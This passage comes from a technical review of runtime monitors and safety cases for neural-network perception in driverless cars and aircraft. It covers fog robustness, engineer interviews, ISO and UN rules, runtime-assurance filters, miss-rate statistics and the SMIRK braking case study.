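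Hu and colleagues scored the visible change in each image from 0 (none) to 1 and found the score at which people's performance began to drop, which was 0.84 for frost. The first requirement is that a network is at least as accurate on images with frost up to that score as on the originals. The second is that the network keeps giving the same answer, right or wrong, which engineers can check without labelling the images.

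None of the 13 networks the team tested met the requirements with 95% confidence, although many came close. Frost lowered the accuracy of ResNet50, a widely used network, from 99.6% to 99.1%. The largest drop was 8 percentage points, for another network on low-resolution images with altered contrast.

The proposal gives engineers a reference point that doesn't depend on their own network. It would also have exposed the weakness in the Florida landing tests, where pilots could still see the runway at dusk but the camera system could not detect it. But the experiment did not include rain or fog, and it covered only recognising cars in still photographs. The limits also depend on the images. The limit for frost was 0.84 on one set of photographs and 0.61 on another, so a developer would need a new experiment with images from the vehicle's own camera.

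The standard also requires nothing in conditions where people can't see. In very dense fog, a car could meet the standard and still hit a pedestrian no driver would have noticed in time. Engineers can use the comparison with people to decide which misses count as the network's failures, but they still need the braking formula to limit the car's speed. For a car with radar, human vision may be too low a standard in fog.

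### Interviews with engineers

Interview studies suggest that engineers find it hard to write such requirements. *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (Heyn, Knauss and colleagues, 2023) reports on ten interviews about safety-critical machine learning, mainly with people from five companies in fields such as cars and telecommunications. It identifies 17 challenges in six groups.

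Five interviewees had difficulty defining the metrics and limits that a monitor should check, and didn't know how a network's confidence relates to whether it is correct. Four could treat the network only as a black box, in one case because the supplier did not want to reveal the details for commercial reasons. A monitor that reads the network's internal activity cannot be used under such an arrangement, however well it performs in tests.

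Interviewees also described drawbacks of monitoring. A car's computer has little spare capacity, and a slow monitor can delay the functions it is meant to protect. One engineer reported that passing the network's detections through a "second opinion" lowered the share of real objects the system reported. This engineer saw in a product the same loss of availability that occurred in the experiments on recorded images.

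Training data raised similar problems. One interviewee's team had a requirement to collect data "under varying weather conditions" and didn't know what that meant. Another interviewee asked how much of the data should show darkness, rain or snow. Unless the requirements specify this, an out-of-distribution monitor has no clear reference for which weather is unfamiliar to the network.

For *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems*, Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues (2023) held seven group interviews with 19 participants from five companies. Participants found it difficult to detect when a car leaves its ODD, because they have to specify what to detect and how accurately. Nine in ten discussed how to break a safety goal down into requirements for individual parts. One described starting from a limit of one collision in a billion hours and dividing it among the system's parts.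 Another considered the classical approach impossible for an autonomous vehicle and expected to discover many requirements through road tests.

Requirements were hardest to break down at the level of data. One participant could specify image sharpness precisely but found that it had no simple relationship with the network's performance. Another asked whether recognising 99% of objects would be good enough. The calculations above show that the answer depends on how long the misses last, how fast the car is travelling and what the fallback can do.

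One participant's team divides the task among several algorithms and sensors so that they are very unlikely to all miss the same pedestrian. This makes the requirement for each part easier to meet, but in fog the calculation is valid only if it accounts for common-cause failures.

Both studies found that engineers lack a clear way to get from a safety goal to a number they can test. But the studies are small, and Hans-Martin Heyn and Eric Knauss worked on both. Company contacts helped choose the interviewees for the first study, and the second recruited partly through the researchers' contacts in the Swedish car industry. Many of the published quotations about monitors come from a single interview. *Automotive Perception Software Development* (2023) reports related problems with data, annotation and suppliers, but it isn't independent confirmation because it analyses the same group interviews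 as Habibullah and colleagues.

Participants in the group interviews kept their numerical targets confidential, so these studies do not show what miss rate or warning time any of the companies requires.

Heyn and colleagues recommend dividing the safety requirements between the network and the monitor. They found that safety often depends on the monitor, and one interviewee argued that it should depend on both. The miss calculation supports this. If the network in the example failed once in 1,000 hours of fog instead of once in 100, the monitor and fallback together could fail in one case in 100 instead of one in 1,000 and still meet the limit. A team would then need far fewer recorded failures to show that they met it.

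## Standards, regulations and the safety case

After a company sets a miss rate for its monitor, it must convince a regulator or its own safety board that the monitor meets it. Standards and regulations determine what its argument has to cover, but they generally let the company choose the numbers.

### Road vehicle standards

Under ISO 26262, which covers hazards from malfunctioning electronics, engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation occurs and how easily a driver could control it. These ratings determine an integrity level from A to D, where D is the strictest. Engineers normally have to develop a monitor to level D if it guards against a level-D hazard. They may then develop the component it checks to a lower level, as long as the two are independent and the monitor can prevent the hazard by itself.

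This arrangement does not cover every failure of a neural network with a monitor. The monitor can fail to recognise fog even when it has no hardware faults or software bugs. That failure falls under ISO 21448, which covers the limits of what a system can do.

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) applies a draft of ISO 21448 to a pedestrian braking system. Under the draft, engineers first identify the conditions that could trigger a hazardous error, such as fog, and judge whether the system's response is acceptable. If it isn't, they change the system, for example by adding a monitor, and assess it again. They then test the hazardous scenarios they know about and search for ones they don't, repeating the whole process until the remaining risk is small enough.

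ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers machine learning in road vehicles, including the training data, the safety argument for a learned component and the safety measures that continue during operation. If the monitor is itself a neural network, the manufacturer needs such evidence for the monitor as well as for the perception network.

### UN rules on automated driving

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The rules take two legal forms, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve a vehicle type before it goes on sale. Other countries, including the United States, can base national rules on the global regulation.

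GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises what the global regulation requires of a manufacturer:

- a safety management system, meaning an organised process for finding and controlling risks,
- tests in simulation, on a track and on real roads,
- a safety case for the entire driving task,
- monitoring and reporting after the vehicles are on the road.

According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the draft did not prescribe a single performance figure. A manufacturer that relies on a perception monitor must therefore justify the monitor's miss rate in its own safety case. This suits a technology whose errors depend heavily on the vehicle and the place, but an approval will mean little if the authority cannot judge the manufacturer's argument. The reporting duty may help, since it could reveal misses that the tests did not.

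Regulation No. 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026. The United Nations sent the draft to the participating countries on 30 July (United Nations, 2026). It will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object by late January 2027.

A separate UN rule covers driver assistance. According to its text on EUR-Lex, such a system "may not be capable of recognizing certain environmental conditions", and the driver is expected to remain in control. The driver is therefore the safeguard when the monitor misses those conditions. The Tesla investigation concerns this arrangement.

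### Aircraft standards

Civil aviation assigns each function a development assurance level, from A (the strictest) to E, that determines how rigorously engineers must develop and check it. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) points out that there is no widely accepted way to determine how often a neural network will fail. An aircraft maker therefore can't simply put a network in charge of a critical function.

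The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's guidance on machine learning includes monitoring a network's inputs to check that they stay within the range and distribution for which the developer has shown good performance. In fog, a range check would accept the bright, low-contrast image from the earlier example, but a distribution check could reject it. The guidance also introduced "learning assurance", a process for documenting and checking how a developer selects data and trains a network. When Fenn and colleagues wrote, it did not yet extend to highly critical functions.

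The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE have been jointly writing ARP6983/ED-324, a process standard for aviation products that contain machine learning. Fenn and colleagues, two of whom sit on the committee, describe a 2022 draft whose advice on system architecture was largely implicit. They were also unsure whether regulators would accept the standard as a way to show compliance. ASTM F3269-21, by contrast, is entirely about one architecture, runtime assurance, which this section explains later.

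### The US drone rule

Part 108 is the US proposal for routine drone flights beyond the pilot's line of sight. Operators currently need permission case by case (CSIS, *Beyond Line of Sight*). The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published the proposal on 7 August 2025. An executive order set a deadline of 2 April 2026 for the final rule (DLA Piper, *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework*, 2025), but the FAA missed it. The law sets a separate deadline of 7 December 2026. As of 3 December, the rule had been under government review since 10 July (Ryan, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, 2026).

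One disputed provision affects what a drone has to perceive, because it would require a crewed aircraft that does not broadcast its position to give way to the drone in certain circumstances. The proposal then relies on the pilot seeing a small drone, which is harder in haze. A drone can locate aircraft that do broadcast by receiving their radio signals, which fog hardly affects. The FAA reopened public comments on this provision in January 2026. Masts, cranes and people on the ground don't broadcast, so a drone would still need to perceive them and detect when it can't do so.

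### Runtime assurance

In runtime assurance, a trusted monitor watches a complex function and replaces its commands when they would lead to danger. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System*, distinguish three types. Take a car in fog whose highest safe speed has fallen to 20 metres per second:

- **Filtering:** the monitor changes the planner's command only as much as necessary, for example by reducing the acceleration.
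- **Switching:** the monitor starts a prepared manoeuvre, such as braking to 20 metres per second, and then returns control to the planner.
- **Latched:** the simpler controller stays in charge until a set condition holds, such as half a minute of clear air.

A filter has to act before the car reaches the limit. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of an aircraft that is still at a permitted distance from another but is approaching too fast to avoid a collision. Their filter therefore tightens its restriction as the limit gets closer. For the car's speed $v$ and speed limit $v_{\max}$, a simple version is

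$$u_{\text{safe}} = \arg\min_u\,(u_{\text{des}} - u)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad u \le \alpha\,(v_{\max} - v)$$

Here $u_{\text{des}}$ is the acceleration the planner requests, $u_{\text{safe}}$ is the acceleration the car carries out, and $\alpha$ sets how early the filter intervenes. If $\alpha$ is 0.5 per second, a car travelling at 18 metres per second may accelerate at no more than 1 m/s². If the planner requests 0.5 m/s², the filter passes it on unchanged, and if it requests 2 m/s², the filter sends 1 m/s². At 20 metres per second, the filter allows no further acceleration. If fog lowers the limit to 20 metres per second while the car is travelling at 29, the filter makes it brake at 4.5 m/s².

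Runtime assurance has a good record where the danger depends on quantities that instruments measure directly. Fenn and colleagues cite a system that steers fighter jets away from the ground. Hobbs and colleagues planned a flight test in which a neural network would fly an aircraft into formation with another. A monitor would use the positions and movements of both aircraft to prevent a collision and keep the network's aircraft inside a permitted area. A safety pilot and a separate set of flight limits would provide further protection, and the test would take place only in daylight and good visibility.

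The car's filter is harder to trust because the speed limit it enforces depends on how far away the perception network can detect a pedestrian, and no instrument measures that distance. If the monitor estimates 100 metres and the true distance is 54, the filter will work as designed but still let the car drive too fast.

### Who checks the monitor?

The usual bargain in aviation is to develop the monitor, the switch and the backup to level A so that the complex function needs only level C. Fenn and colleagues list three conditions for applying this bargain to a neural network:

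1. The network itself meets level C, and the designers have not already used another safeguard to justify lowering its level.
2. The monitor correctly detects every failure condition of the network under all operating conditions.
3. No failure of the network can disable the monitor.

Engineers can meet the third condition by separating the network from its monitors, for example by running them on different computers. The drone in the German flight test did not meet it, because its network and monitors ran on the same computer. The other two conditions are much harder to meet. Many monitors that recognise unfamiliar images are also learned models, so they have the same weakness that kept the network at a lower level. Adding a second monitor to check the first would leave the same problem in the second.

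If the software adjusts the contrast of each image before passing it to both the network and the monitor, an error in that step could mislead both. Engineers would therefore have to develop the adjustment step to level A too. Giving the monitor the raw image avoids this but requires more processing.

#### Simpler checks and separate sensors

One option is a monitor simple enough to verify by conventional means, such as a check on brightness or edges. It needs little computing power and can catch a badly blurred lens. But it is less accurate, because brightness and edges are only loosely related to what the network can detect. In the runway experiments described earlier, such a monitor rejected nearly all the foggy images, including the many that the detector handled correctly.

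Engineers can also give the monitor its own sensor, such as an instrument that measures visibility. The monitor would raise an alarm when visibility falls below the level at which the main system performed well in tests. The extra sensor adds weight and expense, and it works only for conditions engineers already know are harmful. Fenn and colleagues cite the objection that the main system will usually have better sensors than its monitor. This objection is weaker for weather, because a crude instrument can detect thick fog even if it cannot recognise a pedestrian.

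A simple program can check the network's output without interpreting the image. For example, it can reject a result in which a pedestrian moves 30 metres between two frames. However, a road with no pedestrian on it is a plausible output, so the program can't catch the most dangerous error, which is missing a pedestrian who is there.

#### More cautious outputs

Other designs make the output more cautious instead of rejecting it. If the network's estimate of the road's grip is too uncertain, the software can replace it with the worst plausible value. Fenn and colleagues object that this relies on the network's own uncertainty, which may be low when the network is wrong. Some designs also allow a smaller safety margin when the situation appears less risky, but recognising risk is itself a perception task, so the argument becomes circular.

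One design for object detection enlarges each predicted box until it is certain to contain the whole object. Suppose tests show that the predicted and true boxes overlap by at least 0.5, measured as the area they share divided by the total area they cover. In the worst case, the predicted box could cover only the left half of a pedestrian. Because the software enlarges the box evenly around its centre, it must make the box three times as wide to reach the pedestrian's right edge. The mathematics is sound, but boxes that large would make a car brake for people on the pavement. The method also doesn't help when the software fails to detect a pedestrian, because there is no box to enlarge.

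#### A learned monitor with measured performance

The remaining option is to accept a learned monitor and measure how often it misses errors. Training the monitor on different data from the network, or giving it different sensors, makes it less likely to share the network's mistakes. Of these approaches, only a learned monitor can detect subtle failures in an image, but it requires a large set of recorded failures, and current aviation practice offers no clear way to bring such a monitor to level A.

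The most defensible design for weather combines a simple, verified check for severe degradation with a learned monitor for less severe degradation. The safety case can then rely fully on the simple check within its narrow limits, but it should claim no lower miss rate for the learned monitor than tests support.

### A worked safety case for fog

The example below concerns a driverless car and uses the target from the miss-rate calculation in the previous section. The claim is that the car hits a pedestrian it failed to detect in fog no more than once in 10 million hours of driving. The argument has five steps:

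| Argument | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The car drives only when visibility is at least 100 metres. | Tests of its visibility estimate against an instrument | Visibility captures what makes fog dangerous. |
| 2. The network makes a dangerous error in at most 1 of 100 fog episodes. | Recorded drives in fog, with labelled errors | The test fog resembles the fog on the car's routes. |
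| 3. The monitor misses at most 1 in 2,000 of these errors. | The monitor's alarms on the same drives | Fog does not disable the network and the monitor together. |
| 4. Slowing down after an alarm fails to prevent the collision in at most 1 of 2,000 cases. | Track tests and simulations | Slowing down does not cause other collisions. |
| 5. The evidence applies to the cars on the road. | Records of software and sensor versions | Later updates do not change the results. |

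An assessor should attack every one of these assumptions.

#### Conditions missing from the ODD

The visibility limit in step 1 does not account for the state of the car's sensors. With visibility of 150 metres, the car is inside its operational design domain (ODD) even if drops on the camera lens hide a pedestrian 30 metres away. Low sun behind the fog or a film of water on the radar could also cause errors. Listing more conditions helps, but nobody can be sure that the list is complete. A limit on the estimated detection distance would cover more causes, but it would depend on the accuracy of that estimate.

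#### Unrepresentative test weather

Suppose the team recorded most of its fog data on autumn mornings near its test centre, but the car's routes also include a coast where fog arrives at night and the droplets scatter the headlight beams. The error rate in step 2 then comes from a different mix of conditions than the car will meet. The team should compare visibility, light and road type in the test drives with those on the routes, and report the error rate for each set of conditions, because the overall rate can be low even when the rate in dense fog at night is high.

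#### Common-cause failure

Like fog, a shared computer, power supply, sensor window or set of training images can cause the network and the monitor to fail together. For example, if few of the training images show people with umbrellas, two different networks trained on them may both fail to recognise such a person.

Reliability engineers often describe the effect with a single number, the share of failures that have a common cause. Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss 1% of pedestrians. If their failures are independent, both miss the same pedestrian in 1 of 10,000 cases. If 10% of each sensor's failures come from a cause that disables both, the probability is

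$$0.1 \times 0.01 + (0.9 \times 0.01)^2 \approx 0.0011$$

This is about 1 in 900, eleven times as high. A third sensor with the same weaknesses would make the second term negligible but leave the first unchanged, so the probability would still be about 1 in 1,000. A sensor that fog barely affects would reduce the first term, so the choice of sensor matters more than the number of sensors. The share may also vary from small on a clear day to close to 100% in dense fog, so the team should count joint failures in fog directly.

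#### A fallback that causes harm

A vehicle that slows down in fog can be hit from behind. Suppose the monitor raises one false alarm in ten hours, and one needless slowdown in a million leads to such a collision. The fallback would then cause one collision in 10 million hours, which is as many as the whole claim allows, even if it never failed to protect a pedestrian. The claim covers only undetected pedestrians and excludes these collisions, so a complete safety case needs a separate limit for harm from the fallback.

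Irreversible fallbacks need even stronger evidence. Amazon's drones stopped their propellers in the air because of a false reading, and a parachute or forced landing triggered by an alarm could be just as hard to undo.

#### Updates that invalidate old evidence

A new version of the network makes different errors. It also changes the internal values that some monitors check, so an old alarm threshold may no longer work. Even an update to the camera's image processing can shift the brightness and contrast that a monitor depends on.

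The company can run each new version on its stored fog recordings and count the errors and misses again. This is much cheaper than new drives, provided the company kept the raw sensor data. However, engineers who repeatedly adjust the software until it passes will eventually fit it to those recordings. A separate team should therefore hold some recordings back and use them only for the final check. Recordings also can't show how an updated car would respond to an alarm, so step 4 needs new simulations or track tests.

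### Multiplying the probabilities

The rate of undetected errors in fog is a product of three numbers:

$$\text{rate} = \text{fog episodes per hour} \times P(\text{error in an episode}) \times P(\text{miss} \mid \text{error})$$

The last term is the probability of a miss given that the network has made a dangerous error. Suppose the car meets one fog episode in 100 hours. With the values from the safety case, the rate is

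$$0.01 \times 0.01 \times 0.0005 = 5 \times 10^{-8}$$

per hour, or one in 20 million hours. Failures of the fallback add about as many again, which gives one collision in 10 million hours and just meets the target.

The calculation goes wrong if the team measures the miss rate over all fog episodes instead of those with dangerous errors. Suppose the monitor compares the camera with a lidar, and one fog episode in ten is dense. Dense fog makes both the network and the monitor less reliable. The table shows a million fog episodes, or 100 million hours of driving:

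| | Episodes | Dangerous errors | Monitor's miss rate | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light fog | 900,000 | 4,500 | 0.01% | 0.5 |
| Dense fog | 100,000 | 5,500 | 0.41% | 22.5 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.05% on average | 23 |

The average miss rate over all episodes is 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000, as the safety case requires. At that rate, 5 of the 10,000 errors would be missed, but the actual number is 23. The target allows only 10 collisions in this time, so the car fails to meet it even with a perfect fallback.

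In the table, errors and misses are connected only through fog density. The connection could be stronger, for example if the network and the monitor also both fail on dark clothing. At an average miss rate of 0.05%, the monitor would fail in 500 of the million episodes. If all 500 were among the 10,000 with dangerous errors, the true figure would be 100 times the prediction.

### How many episodes a miss rate requires

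Suppose a monitor has a true miss rate $p$, and a team tests it on $n$ independent episodes in which the network makes a dangerous error. The probability that it catches all of them is $(1-p)^n$. To claim with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1%, the team needs enough episodes that a monitor with a 1% miss rate would pass no more than 5% of the time:

$$0.99^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1$$

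The team therefore needs 299 episodes without a miss. A handy approximation is to divide 3 by the miss rate. The requirement grows if the monitor misses any:

| Miss rate to show | No misses | One miss | Two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | 299 episodes | 473 episodes | 628 episodes |

The team has to choose the number of episodes in advance. If it keeps testing after each miss until the figures look good enough, the 95% no longer holds.

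The safety case above requires a much lower miss rate, 1 in 2,000, and showing that takes 5,990 episodes without a miss. The network makes one dangerous error in 10,000 hours of driving, so a fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day would record one a day. The fleet would need about ten months to show a miss rate below 1% and more than 16 years to show 1 in 2,000, and software updates would interrupt the count long before then. Errors would occur 100 times as often if the cars drove only in fog, but collecting enough of them would still take almost 600,000 hours of driving.

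The runway simulations described earlier needed only 19 recorded failures to support a limit of 5%, whereas the method here needs 59. The limit in those simulations is an average over all the sets of failures that the team might have recorded, so a monitor built from an unlucky set can miss more than 5%. With 59 failures, the team can be 95% confident that the particular monitor it tested stays within the limit.

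Independence is the hardest condition to meet. Ten errors on one foggy morning involve the same fog, light and perhaps the same road. If each foggy morning provides $m$ episodes and the correlation between their results is $\rho$, the effective number is roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

If episodes from the same morning have a correlation of 0.5, 300 episodes from 30 mornings are equivalent to about 55 independent ones. Even if the monitor missed none of the 300, the team could claim only a miss rate below about 5%. Counting individual frames would overstate the evidence far more, since a ten-second episode at ten frames per second would count as 100 tests.

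These numbers limit what a safety case can reasonably require of a learned monitor. A manufacturer can plausibly show a miss rate of 1%, perhaps somewhat less. The rest of the protection has to come from a better network, a lower speed or a stricter weather limit. In the example, halving the network's error rate helps as much as halving the monitor's miss rate, and the team needs far fewer hours of driving to measure the network's improvement.

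### A published safety case: SMIRK

Companies rarely publish their safety cases. Borg and colleagues wrote one for SMIRK, an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians, and released it with the software and data. They followed AMLAS, a method from the University of York that divides the work into six stages, from safety requirements to deployment, and produces 34 pieces of documentation. SMIRK runs only in a simulator, and its developers warn against using it in a real vehicle.

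The system works as follows:

1. A radar finds an object that the car would hit in less than 4 seconds.
2. A neural network checks whether the camera image shows a pedestrian there.
3. If it does, an autoencoder compares that part of the image with the training data, using reconstruction error.
4. If the image looks familiar and passes some simple plausibility rules, the car brakes with full force.

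The autoencoder is an out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor whose alarm prevents the car from braking, the opposite effect from the alarms in the fog example. According to the team's hazard analysis, this is because the driver can still brake if the system misses a pedestrian, but nobody can counteract emergency braking for an object that isn't a pedestrian. The monitor runs only after the network has detected a pedestrian, so it guards against needless braking but cannot catch a missed pedestrian.

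#### What the tests showed

Engineers from another organisation tested the system on images the developers had not used. The images showed a businesswoman, a child and a construction worker, along with cubes and pyramids that should not trigger braking.

| | Limit | Network alone | With monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |

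The monitor rejected all the cubes and pyramids, and without it the system would have exceeded the limit for false detections. However, the monitor also raised the share of missed pedestrians almost eighteenfold. Both rates were within their limits with the monitor in place, so Borg and colleagues count the result as a success.

However, the monitor added 2,762 misses, all within 50 metres of the car, and 2,546 of them were images of the construction worker. The training images showed two men and a woman in casual or business clothes, so the monitor apparently treated the worker as unfamiliar. That was arguably correct, but it caused the system to miss a pedestrian. SMIRK also keeps rejecting an object once the monitor has rejected it, so one false alarm can disable braking for the rest of the approach.

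Another requirement allows two or more misses in at most 1% of five-image sequences, but the results table uses a limit of 3%. With the monitor, 2.3% of sequences had two or more misses, which meets the limit in the table but not the one in the requirement. Without the monitor, the rate was 0.13%. Readers can find this discrepancy only because the team published everything, which is a strong argument for open safety cases.

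The team then tested the whole system in 25 simulated scenarios with a pedestrian. SMIRK braked every time and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 to 20 metres from the car. The team chose the scenarios to cover combinations of speed, distance and direction, so they were not a random sample. Even if they had been, 25 successes would support only a claim that the system fails to brake in less than about 11% of cases.

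#### Gaps in the SMIRK case

SMIRK's ODD includes only clear daytime weather with the sun overhead, a clean sensor, a rural road and at most one pedestrian. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that they did not systematically study how the safety case would transfer to a real vehicle. The simulated scenes contain little besides the road and the objects the team added, so there was little the network could mistake for a pedestrian. All simulated pedestrians also have the same radar signature. The monitor was unreliable at close range, and the team switched it off for objects less than 10 metres away.

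An earlier version of SMIRK's monitor examined the whole image. It showed promise at recognising nightfall and heavy fog but could not distinguish a pedestrian from a simple shape, because the background affected its output more than the object did. The team therefore restricted the monitor to the area around the detected object. This suited the hazard SMIRK was designed to address, but a car that also had to detect fog would need a second monitor with its own requirements and evidence.
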